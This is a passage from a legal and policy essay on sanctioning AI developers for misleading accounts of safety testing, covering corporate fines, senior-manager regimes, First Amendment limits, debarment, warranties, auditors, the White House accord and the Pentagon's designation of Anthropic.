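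A conduct code can work even if the philosophical dispute is never settled. A company only has to be able to understand a rule, change its procedures to follow it, explain itself when challenged, and lose something if it disobeys. The banks and drug companies described earlier can do all of this. In a doctoral thesis, Salviato likewise proposes treating companies as morally responsible for practical reasons, even if they lack genuine agency. Caulfield and Laufer (2019) dislike such reasoning and complain that people too often reduce corporate moral agency to fictions and "obvious instrumentalism". Their complaint is fair if officials speak of a company's guilt but care only about results. An enforcing body can avoid this problem by finding only that the company misled readers and broke a rule it had accepted.

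Agency matters more when a penalty depends on what the company knew. Suppose that, in the running example, the testers knew about the 12 successful attacks but not the published claim, while the publicist knew about the claim but not the attacks, so no individual lied. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what a bank's employees knew. Another appeals court rejected that approach in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about false claims to the government. The second court had the better view of dishonesty, because combining what innocent employees knew does not make their company a liar. But a company that lets its publicists write about tests without consulting the testers has been careless, and an enforcing body can show this from the company's procedures alone.

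### Who pays when a company is fined

The law professor John Coffee set out the classic case against corporate fines in "No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick" (1981). One problem is that a company may have too little money for a fine to deter it. If a developer expects to gain $20 million from a misleading claim and sees a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be at least $200 million to make the claim unprofitable on average. A developer worth $150 million could not pay that much.

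The other problem is that a fine large enough to deter also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Shareholders lose money, employees may lose their jobs, and customers may pay higher prices. The usual example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. After its conviction in 2002 for obstructing the investigation of its client Enron, it gave up auditing public companies, and most of its roughly 28,000 US employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Many clients had left before the verdict, so the conviction was not the only cause of the firm's collapse.

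Hasnas goes further, arguing that calling companies morally responsible is acceptable only if it does not authorise punishing them as collective entities. But this would protect shareholders too much, because those who owned shares when a false claim raised sales profited from it, and limited liability caps their losses at what they invested. The argument is stronger for employees and for investors who bought shares after the misconduct.

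Coffee still favored punishing companies, but with an "equity fine", which a company pays in new shares instead of cash. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has 100 million shares and owes $50 million. It issues about 5.3 million new shares to a public fund, and each existing share falls in value from $10 to $9.50. The company keeps its cash, so it has less reason to dismiss staff or raise prices. The drawback for AI is that developers often pay their staff partly in shares, so a red-teamer who had objected to the misleading claim would lose the same percentage of their shares' value as the manager who approved it.

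Conditions on the business can be more precise. In 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred the bank Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank had to improve its governance and risk controls before the Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025. A similar condition could bar an AI developer from publishing any claim about its testing until an outside examiner had checked it against the records. This would hardly affect customers, except by giving them more reliable information. However, it would require a regulator or a contract with the power to impose it, and someone would have to pay for the examiner.

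Penalties on executives avoid most of the harm to bystanders. Wells Fargo's former chief executive, John Stumpf, paid $17.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from banking in 2020. US law can sometimes reach executives who did not know about a breach. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem but had not. He was fined only $250. The court also accepted that an executive who was powerless to prevent a breach would have a defence.

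Companies may choose someone to take the blame. In *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984), the criminologist John Braithwaite reported that executives in the American drug industry told him some companies had a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". An AI developer could give the same role to whoever certifies its system cards.

Since 2016, Britain's senior-manager regime has required banks to divide their main responsibilities among named senior managers, whom the regulators approve before they start. If a bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager, but only if it proves that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Conduct rules also require managers to act with integrity and due skill, care and diligence.

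Two cases suggest how this might work for safety claims. When the bank TSB moved to a new computer system in 2018, many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023, a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank had adequate assurance that its supplier was ready. A manager who accepts that outside experts were happy with a model, without asking which version they saw, makes a similar mistake. In the second case, the Financial Conduct Authority banned Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, from senior roles in finance for approving a letter from the bank that misled the authority about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but reduced his fine to about £1.1 million.

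Staley was in effect held to a professional's standard of integrity, although he did not belong to a traditional profession. A similar rule for AI could require each large developer to name the executive responsible for its public safety claims, and to show that this person can see every test result and block publication of the claims. Coffee's argument is therefore a good reason to use other penalties besides fines, but not a good reason to leave companies and their managers unpunished.

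### The bargain that professionals make

Professionals accept extra duties in return for benefits. Doctors, for example, must follow their profession's rules, and in return the state stops unlicensed people from competing with them. AI developers have no such protection, since anyone with enough money and talent may compete with them. Holding them to a professional's duties therefore seems to burden them without giving them what professionals get in return.

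One reply is that developers publish their own safety standards and ask the public to trust them, so they have little reason to object when readers expect them to follow those standards. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises within two years.

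The reply justifies less than it appears to. A company that promises to test for biological risks has not promised to meet every duty a profession might invent. A company may also change a voluntary policy, provided it announces the change before departing from the old policy and does not misrepresent the policy's history. And if only companies that published standards had duties, companies would have an incentive to publish none.

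A better reply is that the duty to be honest does not depend on the bargain. Plumbers and shopkeepers may not deceive customers either, even though they get no protected market in return. The bargain helps explain more demanding duties, such as a lawyer's duty to put the client's interests ahead of their own. It gives developers a good argument against a code that required them to put public safety ahead of profit in every decision, but almost none against a rule requiring them to describe their tests accurately.

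Lawmakers could also offer developers protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, and could reasonably ask them to accept stricter duties in return. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball for government-licensed private standards bodies, whose standards would be linked to developers' civil liability for such misuse. But the protection should not cover losses caused by a developer's own misleading claims, because customers would then bear those losses without having agreed to the arrangement.

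### Fair notice and penalties after the event

A company must be able to find out in advance what a rule forbids, a principle lawyers call fair notice. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters for brief swearing and nudity because the regulator had adopted its stricter policy only after the programmes aired.

AI developers have reason to worry about vague standards. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of advanced models on "unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, a developer can't know in advance what would satisfy officials. A conduct body that punished "irresponsible" testing would create the same problem unless it first published what responsible testing involved.

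A general rule can still be fair. After hackers repeatedly broke into its systems, the hotel company Wyndham argued in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015) that the FTC had never told it which security measures the law required. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute, not to a detailed list of measures. A developer that hides a failed test has at least as much warning as Wyndham did.

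This doesn't fully answer the objection to penalising lawful conduct. Even someone who knows that their conduct is wrong may have relied on there being no penalty for it. The US Constitution bans retroactive criminal punishment, and the Supreme Court held in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that courts should presume that new civil laws do not apply to past conduct unless lawmakers clearly say otherwise. The constitutional limits often wouldn't bind a private body, but the reasons for them would still apply.

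An AI code should therefore cover only statements that a developer publishes or repeats after accepting the code. Because readers may rely on old system cards for years, the body could give developers three months to correct existing documents without penalty, then treat any misleading statement still online as a new one. When it interprets a disputed phrase for the first time, it could order a correction but save heavier sanctions for later cases. Critics could meanwhile publish accurate criticism of the old statements, since fair notice limits only penalties.

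### Professional speech after *Chiles v. Salazar*

Disciplining people for safety claims punishes speech, so in the United States the First Amendment may limit it. Some lower courts used to give governments extra freedom to regulate "professional speech", meaning what licensed people say in their work. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to tell patients about free or cheap state services, including abortion. The court held, five to four, that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment.

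The court said it had allowed more regulation of professionals' speech in two situations. A government may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, and it may regulate conduct when doing so affects speech only incidentally. For example, a surgeon who operates without explaining the risks has not obtained proper consent.

The US Supreme Court applied this reasoning to professional discipline in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, with penalties of a fine, probation or loss of licence. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law. On 31 March 2026 the court ruled for her by eight votes to one. It held that the law, as applied to her, regulated speech according to viewpoint, because she could support a client's identity but not help the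 client try to change it. The court sent the case back to the lower courts.

Colorado had compared its ban to licensing and malpractice law. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied for the majority that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a person's qualifications, not their point of view, and that a malpractice claim requires proof that the professional injured someone. He added that a profession's prevailing standard of care can't set the limit of what its members may say.

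Commentators disagree about the ruling. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the ruling dramatically shrinks the power of professions and governments to limit what professionals say. Chemerinsky (2026), in *Conversion therapy and professional speech*, warns that it could endanger countless other rules. By contrast, Bloomberg Government's *Doctors Can’t Be Made to Check Their Judgment at Exam Room Door* accepts that some professionals may now give dangerous advice, but considers it worse to let rulers decide what is true.

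In her dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson listed existing rules that limit what professionals say. One Kansas rule bars practitioners from making claims of professional superiority that they can't substantiate. It resembles a rule against unsupported safety claims, but her main concern was speech during treatment. The majority confirmed that fraud remains one of the historic exceptions to the usual protection for speech, and older decisions hold that misleading commercial speech isn't protected either.

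Therefore, a licensing board could probably still discipline an AI engineer who knowingly told customers that experts had tested the final model when they had not. It would have much more trouble disciplining an engineer who wrote, "In my judgment, two days of testing was enough." Even if most specialists disagreed, that would be a weak basis for taking away a licence after *Chiles*. If the model really was tested for two days, readers could judge the opinion for themselves.

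Careless false statements would be harder for the board to punish. To prove fraud in *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), a state had to show that a fundraiser knew its statement was false and meant to mislead donors. An engineer's carelessness would not meet that test. The board would instead have to argue that the system card was commercial speech. The Nike case supports that argument in California but does not settle it elsewhere. The argument would be weaker if the engineer had made the same mistake in an academic talk.

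A rule's wording also affects its chances in court. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law restricting speech on a subject without favouring either side would raise a harder question. A ban on "unduly reassuring" statements about AI would look one-sided, because a developer could still exaggerate its model's danger to make it seem powerful. A ban on any materially false account of a test would cover exaggerations of both safety and danger.

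A private code avoids most of these problems because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private bodies. But if a state made membership compulsory and let the body running the code stop a company from trading, courts might treat that body's penalties as government action and apply the First Amendment to them. The registration law suggested earlier would make it harder for companies to escape the code, but it would also give them stronger grounds to challenge it in court.

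### Regulating the company, the model or the individual

Lawmakers who accept that developers should have these duties must still decide which developers to cover. Current state laws mostly base coverage on the model, so a developer is covered only if it has used enough computing power to train one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for basing coverage on the company instead. As an illustration, it suggests covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI.

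Some argue that computing power is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many leading ones at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in a California bill vetoed later that month. Models like it improve when they have more time to work on an answer, which a count of training operations doesn't capture. The count is also open to dispute. For example, regulators would have to decide whether to include a failed training run or the computing used to generate artificial training data.

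A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid those questions but create a worse incentive. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a company came under regulation only once it found that its model was dangerous, it would have a reason not to look for danger or disclose what it found. That would encourage the omissions that make an account of testing misleading.

Their other main argument is that many risks come from how a company operates. A thief might steal its research secrets, or an employee might sabotage its monitoring. They compare developers to banks rather than drug makers, because at a bank a failure in the company's processes can quickly make a safe product risky, while a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A company-level law could require regular disclosures about all of a developer's models, and perhaps a chief risk officer who reports directly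 to the board. That officer would be a natural choice to take responsibility for safety claims under a senior-manager regime.

Others defend compute thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that training compute was the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that need further scrutiny, partly because it correlates with capability and risk. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls such thresholds the best tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of threshold and concluded that generic ones based on the developer are generally undesirable. All three predate Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, so they do not answer its arguments directly.

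Another option is to measure performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This measure tracks capability more closely than spending does, but a company might not know whether it was covered until it saw its rivals' results.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that a developer might split its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a trick would be obvious. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. They admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate those companies, but argue that the largest developers would still need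 their own rules.

The second objection rules out using their threshold for a rule on honesty. The mid-sized developer in the running example almost certainly spends less than $1 billion a year, so their law would not cover it, and neither does SB 53. A spending threshold makes sense for expensive duties, such as yearly audits or a chief risk officer. But a duty to describe tests accurately should apply to every company that advertises its testing, as the model correction duty does.

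The case for making the company the main target is still persuasive when the problem is a misleading account of safety testing. The company publishes the system card, keeps the test records and earns the money from sales. A rule aimed only at the model would naturally lead to restrictions on it, which might harm customers even if the model was safe enough for their purposes. A rule aimed only at individuals would give the company a reason to find a scapegoat.

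Even so, the rule must refer to particular models. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid legal disputes over when a changed model counts as a new one, and would let developers decide this themselves for some purposes. For safety claims, a developer could choose its own version labels as long as it used the same ones in its test records and public documents. In the running example, the experts' report would then carry a different label from the model on sale, and the manager who approved the system card would have to explain why the card did not mention it.

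## Sanctions by buyers, auditors and public critics, and their legal limits

Without a conduct code or a new statute, a buyer can stop buying, an insurer can cancel a policy, an evaluator can withdraw its name, and a critic can publish what they know. The developer in the running example, whose outside experts spent two days on an earlier version of its model, may face no other penalty. Hardly anyone reviews these sanctions before they take effect, so the law limits them mainly afterwards. It limits officials more strictly than private critics.

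### Government buyers

The US government is supposed to buy only from "responsible" companies. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, requires a contracting officer to determine before each award that the company has a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. An officer who learned that the developer had hidden 12 successful attacks on its safeguards could refuse it a contract, even if hiding them broke no law. The refusal would cover only that contract.

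Debarment shuts a company out of new contracts across the executive branch, usually for up to three years. Most of the grounds involve a conviction, a civil judgment or a serious breach of a government contract, but the regulation also allows debarment for any other cause "of so serious or compelling a nature" that it affects the company's present responsibility. Deliberately misreporting a safety test could qualify. Without a conviction or judgment, the agency must show that the misconduct more likely than not occurred. It can also suspend a company on weaker evidence during an investigation if it needs to act immediately.

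The agency must give the company notice and its reasons, and the company then has 30 days to respond. If the two sides genuinely dispute important facts, the company can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. An agency can't avoid these steps by rejecting all of the company's bids without telling it why. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), military officers turned down a milk supplier because they doubted its integrity, but did not tell it of the accusation. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to notice and a chance to answer.

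Under the regulation, agencies may debar a company only to protect the government, not to punish the company, so they must consider whether they can trust it now. A developer that has corrected its system card and changed how it approves claims might avoid debarment, however badly it behaved before. Agencies often settle for an administrative agreement, under which the company stays eligible for government contracts but accepts conditions such as an outside monitor.

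The sanction is weakest when the government needs the supplier. In 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units because Boeing staff had obtained thousands of pages of a rival's documents. During the 20-month suspension, the Air Force made exceptions to buy Boeing rocket launches. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so agencies would probably make exceptions for them too. Suspension would also have little effect on a developer with no government customers.

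### Warranties about testing

A private customer can turn a claim about testing into a term of its contract. A seller that warrants a fact promises that it is true, and generally owes compensation if it is false, even if the seller made an honest mistake. The software firm that built a tutoring product could have asked for this clause:

> The supplier warrants that its published account of safety testing is accurate and leaves out no result known to the supplier whose omission would make the account misleading. The supplier will notify the customer within five business days of learning otherwise.

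The developer would have breached this warranty on the day it signed. The firm could claim its losses in court, but it would be better protected if the contract also set out remedies. The most useful would be a refund, the cost of moving to another model, cover for claims by the firm's own customers, and a right to end the contract without a termination fee.

Without such a clause, the contract may limit the firm's claim. Standard software terms usually provide the product "as is", limit the seller's liability to about a year's fees, and state that the contract is the whole agreement, which can exclude anything promised in a system card. If the firm pays $10,000 a month and spends $400,000 rebuilding its product, a limit of 12 months' fees would let it recover at most $120,000.

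Some courts treat deliberate lies differently. In *ABRY Partners v. F&W Acquisition* (2006), a case about the sale of a company, a Delaware court held that a seller can't use a liability limit to protect itself if it knowingly lied in the contract. But the court also accepted that a buyer can sign away the right to rely on statements made outside the contract. On that reasoning, a lie in a warranty would be much riskier for the developer than the same lie in a system card.

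Small customers often can't negotiate the developer's terms. A hospital chain or a cloud company that resells the model has more bargaining power. If a few large buyers insisted on the same warranty, the developer might find it simpler to offer it to everyone.

### Insurers

An insurer can ask a developer about its safety testing before setting a price for coverage. If the developer gives a materially false answer, the insurer can often rescind the policy, treating it as if it had never existed. In 2022 Travelers sued to rescind a cyber insurance policy, alleging that its customer, International Control Services, had misstated how it used multi-factor authentication, an extra check on people logging in. The customer agreed to the rescission.

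A developer facing a large lawsuit could lose far more from rescission of its insurance policy than from the $1 million penalty in SB 53. But the people it harmed might then win in court and not be fully paid, because the developer would have no insurance and might have too little money. A policy could instead require the insurer to pay the victims and the developer to repay the insurer.

An insurer also has to know which questions to ask. A developer can truthfully answer yes to "Do you test your models?" without revealing anything useful. Asking which version was tested, how many hours were spent and how many attacks succeeded would be better, but insurers have few past AI losses from which to learn which answers predict trouble. Some have responded by excluding AI from ordinary business policies, and insurers can't penalize a developer by withdrawing cover it doesn't have.

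### Auditors and verifiers under California's new laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Both create penalties for auditors but none for a developer that misleads them.

SB 813 (GovBuddy, 2026) lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. A verifier may charge the developer market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result.

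The agency must also write procedures for suspending a verifier or ending its designation, and these must take into account material misrepresentations in the verifier's own audit reports. Suppose the developer in the example hired a verifier and gave it only the experts' results. If the verifier repeated those results without checking them, the agency might question the verifier's competence, but the act would not penalize the developer.

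Withholding results could still hurt the developer in court. SB 813 makes an audit done to a standard identified under the act "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model. A developer would normally cite such an audit as evidence that it had been careful. If the plaintiff could show that the developer had withheld the 12 successful attacks from the verifier, the audit would become evidence against the developer.

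AB 1405 sets rules for a wider group of auditors, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From 2029, anyone who sells audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law must join a public register. The auditor must give the company a signed report that describes any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. The auditor must also keep the documents behind its results for at least ten years, so a later investigator may be able to prove what the developer handed over.

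The weakness of AB 1405 is that the auditor gives its report to the developer and neither has to publish it. A developer could therefore advertise that it had passed an audit and leave out the page on what the auditor never saw. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register, after notice and a chance to correct the breach, and refer it to the Attorney General. The act protects an auditor's employees who report their own employer's breaches, but not those who report that a client deceived them. Much voluntary testing, including red-teaming unrelated to any legal requirement, would fall outside the act.

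A misled auditor can rely on its contract or a fraud claim, and the state can use SB 53 or consumer law if the developer then misleads the public. Financial auditors have better protection because federal rules adopted after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s forbid directors and officers of listed companies to mislead them. California could add a similar ban to AB 1405, and the ban would fill the gap in both laws if it also covered verifiers.

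### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies even more on the companies' cooperation. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which quotes most of the text, lists the four layers of oversight each company agreed to: controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

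Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. In practice each company chooses its own auditor. The accord's four layers include neither publication of the auditor's findings nor a penalty for a company that misleads the auditor. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called the approach corporate "self-policing".

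The board committee is the most promising part of the accord. It receives reports from the external auditor as well as the company's own teams, and must make sure the company fixes any problems. An auditor that suspects managers of hiding test results can therefore bypass them and tell the directors, who can demand the records, correct the company's public statements or dismiss the people responsible.

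Shareholders may be able to sue directors who ignore an auditor's warning. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), they sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had made no effort to monitor food safety. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so their directors are subject to the same law. Shareholders would have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, which is difficult, but a letter from the auditor that a board committee received and never answered would be strong evidence.

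The mid-sized developer in the example did not sign the accord. If a signatory misled the public about its audit, no one would have a remedy under the accord, although the FTC might treat the broken promise as deceptive.

### Evaluators who contradict a developer

The experts in the example don't need official power to tell people how little they tested. They could publish the dates and the version number and let readers draw the conclusion.

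Evaluators sometimes disclose the limits of their tests as a routine part of reporting. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, METR published its own report on its tests, which said they had been done in a relatively short time. Such a statement doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and it lets readers judge how much the tests were worth.

An evaluator can also refuse further work and tell the developer to stop using its name. Leaving quietly achieves little, because the old claim stays online and customers may not notice the departure. Accounting has a better procedure, at least for listed US companies. When the auditor resigns, the company must announce it within four business days and describe certain disagreements with the auditor. It must also file a letter in which the auditor says whether it agrees with the company's account of the resignation.

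AI evaluators could get much the same protection by contract if they asked for it before starting work. The contract would let them correct any public description of their tests and announce that they had withdrawn. Apollo has a more limited right, to disclose that OpenAI has refused it information. Without such terms, a confidentiality agreement may prevent evaluators from correcting even a plainly false statement.

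An evaluator that publicly contradicts a developer may lose its contract, worry other clients, and lose access to the developer's next model. A group of evaluators could reduce this risk by adopting the same correction clause, because a developer could not then avoid the clause by hiring a more compliant evaluator. The group would need legal advice first, since its members compete with one another and antitrust law would apply to the agreement.

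### Hearings, trackers and ratings

Legislators can call a developer's managers to a public hearing or send them written questions. Committees of the US Congress can also subpoena witnesses and documents. They can't fine a company for misleading customers, but a manager who knowingly repeats a materially false claim to a congressional investigation may commit a crime, even if it was lawful to make the same claim in a system card. Specific questions, such as "How many hours did the outside experts spend on the released version?", are therefore more useful than asking whether the company takes safety seriously, which a manager can answer without stating any facts.

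Congress must have a legislative purpose to investigate. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court said that Congress has no power to expose people merely for the sake of exposure. A committee considering a law on AI testing would easily meet this requirement. Hearings more often fail because members use up their time on speeches and the witness promises to send details later.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had made the model public in March but published a detailed account of its safety testing only about a month later. The company replied that it was honouring its commitments. The letter could not force Google to do anything, but it put a specific accusation and the company's answer on record.

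Watchdogs can press AI developers for longer than most politicians can. The Midas Project, which challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, tracks whether developers keep their safety promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. No company scored higher than a C+ in the July 2025 edition.

A grade is easy to quote and helps customers compare suppliers, but it is a poor way to censure one misleading claim because it combines many unrelated practices. A developer could misreport a biological test and still earn points for its whistleblower policy. Ratings based on published documents, such as the scores for the White House commitments, can even reward the deception. A tracker that lists each disputed claim with the evidence and the company's reply is less convenient but fairer. It should also record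 corrections, because companies have less reason to make them if they can never clear their record.

### What a damaged reputation costs

Research on financial misconduct suggests that bad publicity can cost a company much more than the official penalty. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. They measured how far share prices fell as the news came out, subtracted the part that reflected corrected accounts and expected legal penalties, and treated the rest as lost reputation, meaning lower future sales and higher costs of dealing with suppliers and lenders.

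For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost on average that dollar, another $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation. Estimating the reputational loss requires separating the causes of a fall in share price, which is difficult, but the gap between that loss and the legal penalties is too large to dismiss easily.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined British companies penalized by British authorities. The authorities generally announced a case only when they imposed the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and the fine together. Reputational losses were on average nearly nine times as large as the fines. The study found these losses only when a company had wronged people it traded with, such as customers or investors, and not when the victims were outsiders.

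Studies of pollution have found something similar. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies caught breaking US environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so almost none of the loss came from damage to their reputations. Customers have little selfish reason to leave a company whose pollution harms other people.

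The most dangerous false claims could cost a developer the least, so public censure is an unreliable way to protect the public. The tutoring firm was misled about something it had bought, so it and similar customers might well leave. But the people most at risk from a false claim about biological weapons mostly have no dealings with the developer, and on this evidence the market penalty for misleading them would be very small.

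AI may be different, because customers may conclude that a company willing to mislead the public would mislead them too, and researchers who care about safety can move to a rival. But these studies cover listed companies that authorities had accused or penalised for breaking rules. A misleading claim that broke no rule might attract less attention and do the company less damage. Critics can improve their chances by showing customers and investors exactly how the false claim affects them.

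### When officials put pressure on others

Officials may want to punish a developer by telling buyers and insurers to drop it. The Supreme Court explained when this is unlawful in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024).

Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. After a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, she urged companies to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. The NRA alleged that she also met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment by coercing others in order to suppress the NRA's advocacy.

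Officials may still criticise a company and try to persuade others to avoid it. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, the court considered the official's tone, her power over the people she spoke to, whether they took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. A governor who tells hospitals that a system card is misleading and shows them the evidence would usually be acting lawfully. A regulator who tells a cloud company to stop serving the developer or face a long inspection probably would not be, especially if the developer had also criticised the regulator.

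The official could correctly reply that misleading commercial claims have no First Amendment protection, but a court would ask whether the official was really targeting a false claim or the developer's opinions. The official could best show that the target was the false claim by acting openly against the developer under a law that covers the claim, instead of working through the developer's suppliers. The question could soon matter in New York, because the office that will administer the RAISE Act is part of the department that Vullo used to run.

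Despite the ruling, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A developer that lost its suppliers in the same way might win its argument years later and still recover nothing from the official.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The rulings on Anthropic show how far the government can go when it is the customer, although the dispute was not about a misleading account of testing. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, partly because it did not believe, based on the models' training and testing, that they were safe for those uses. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. They told federal agencies to stop using its products and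 barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results under different statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the two definitions of risk, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) covers the constitutional arguments.

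| Issue | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", which does not cover enforcing contract limits in good faith | The chance that anyone may "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive, which covers training Claude to refuse tasks |
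| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough, given the urgency |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims, with a permanent injunction | For the government, by two votes to one |

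The California judge relied heavily on the government's own records. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and argued instead that it could not trust a company that had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic across the market for criticising it.

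According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority in Washington thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage" because Anthropic had trained its restrictions into the model. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that on the majority's reading a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

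Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. For now, the injunction covers one designation and the other remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). The company was subject to that second designation for more than six months before the court ruled on it. While the case was pending, the court described the stakes for Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

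An agency that wanted to drop a developer for misreporting its tests would have a much better case than the Pentagon had in California, if it acted because of the false claim and not the developer's politics. It should record its evidence before deciding, let the developer respond, and limit the exclusion to government work. The debarment rules already require most of this. The supply chain statutes are a poor substitute, because a false system card does not sabotage or manipulate the model it describes.

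The Washington ruling could also make developers less honest. Anthropic told a customer what it thought its model could not safely do, and restricted the model accordingly. If such restrictions can lead to exclusion, another developer may decide not to disclose its doubts about its tests.

### The risk of defamation

A developer can sue a private critic for defamation if the critic publishes a false and damaging statement of fact about it. In the United States, a developer that counts as a public figure must also prove that the critic knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Well-known developers would often count as public figures in disputes over their safety claims, but smaller ones might not.

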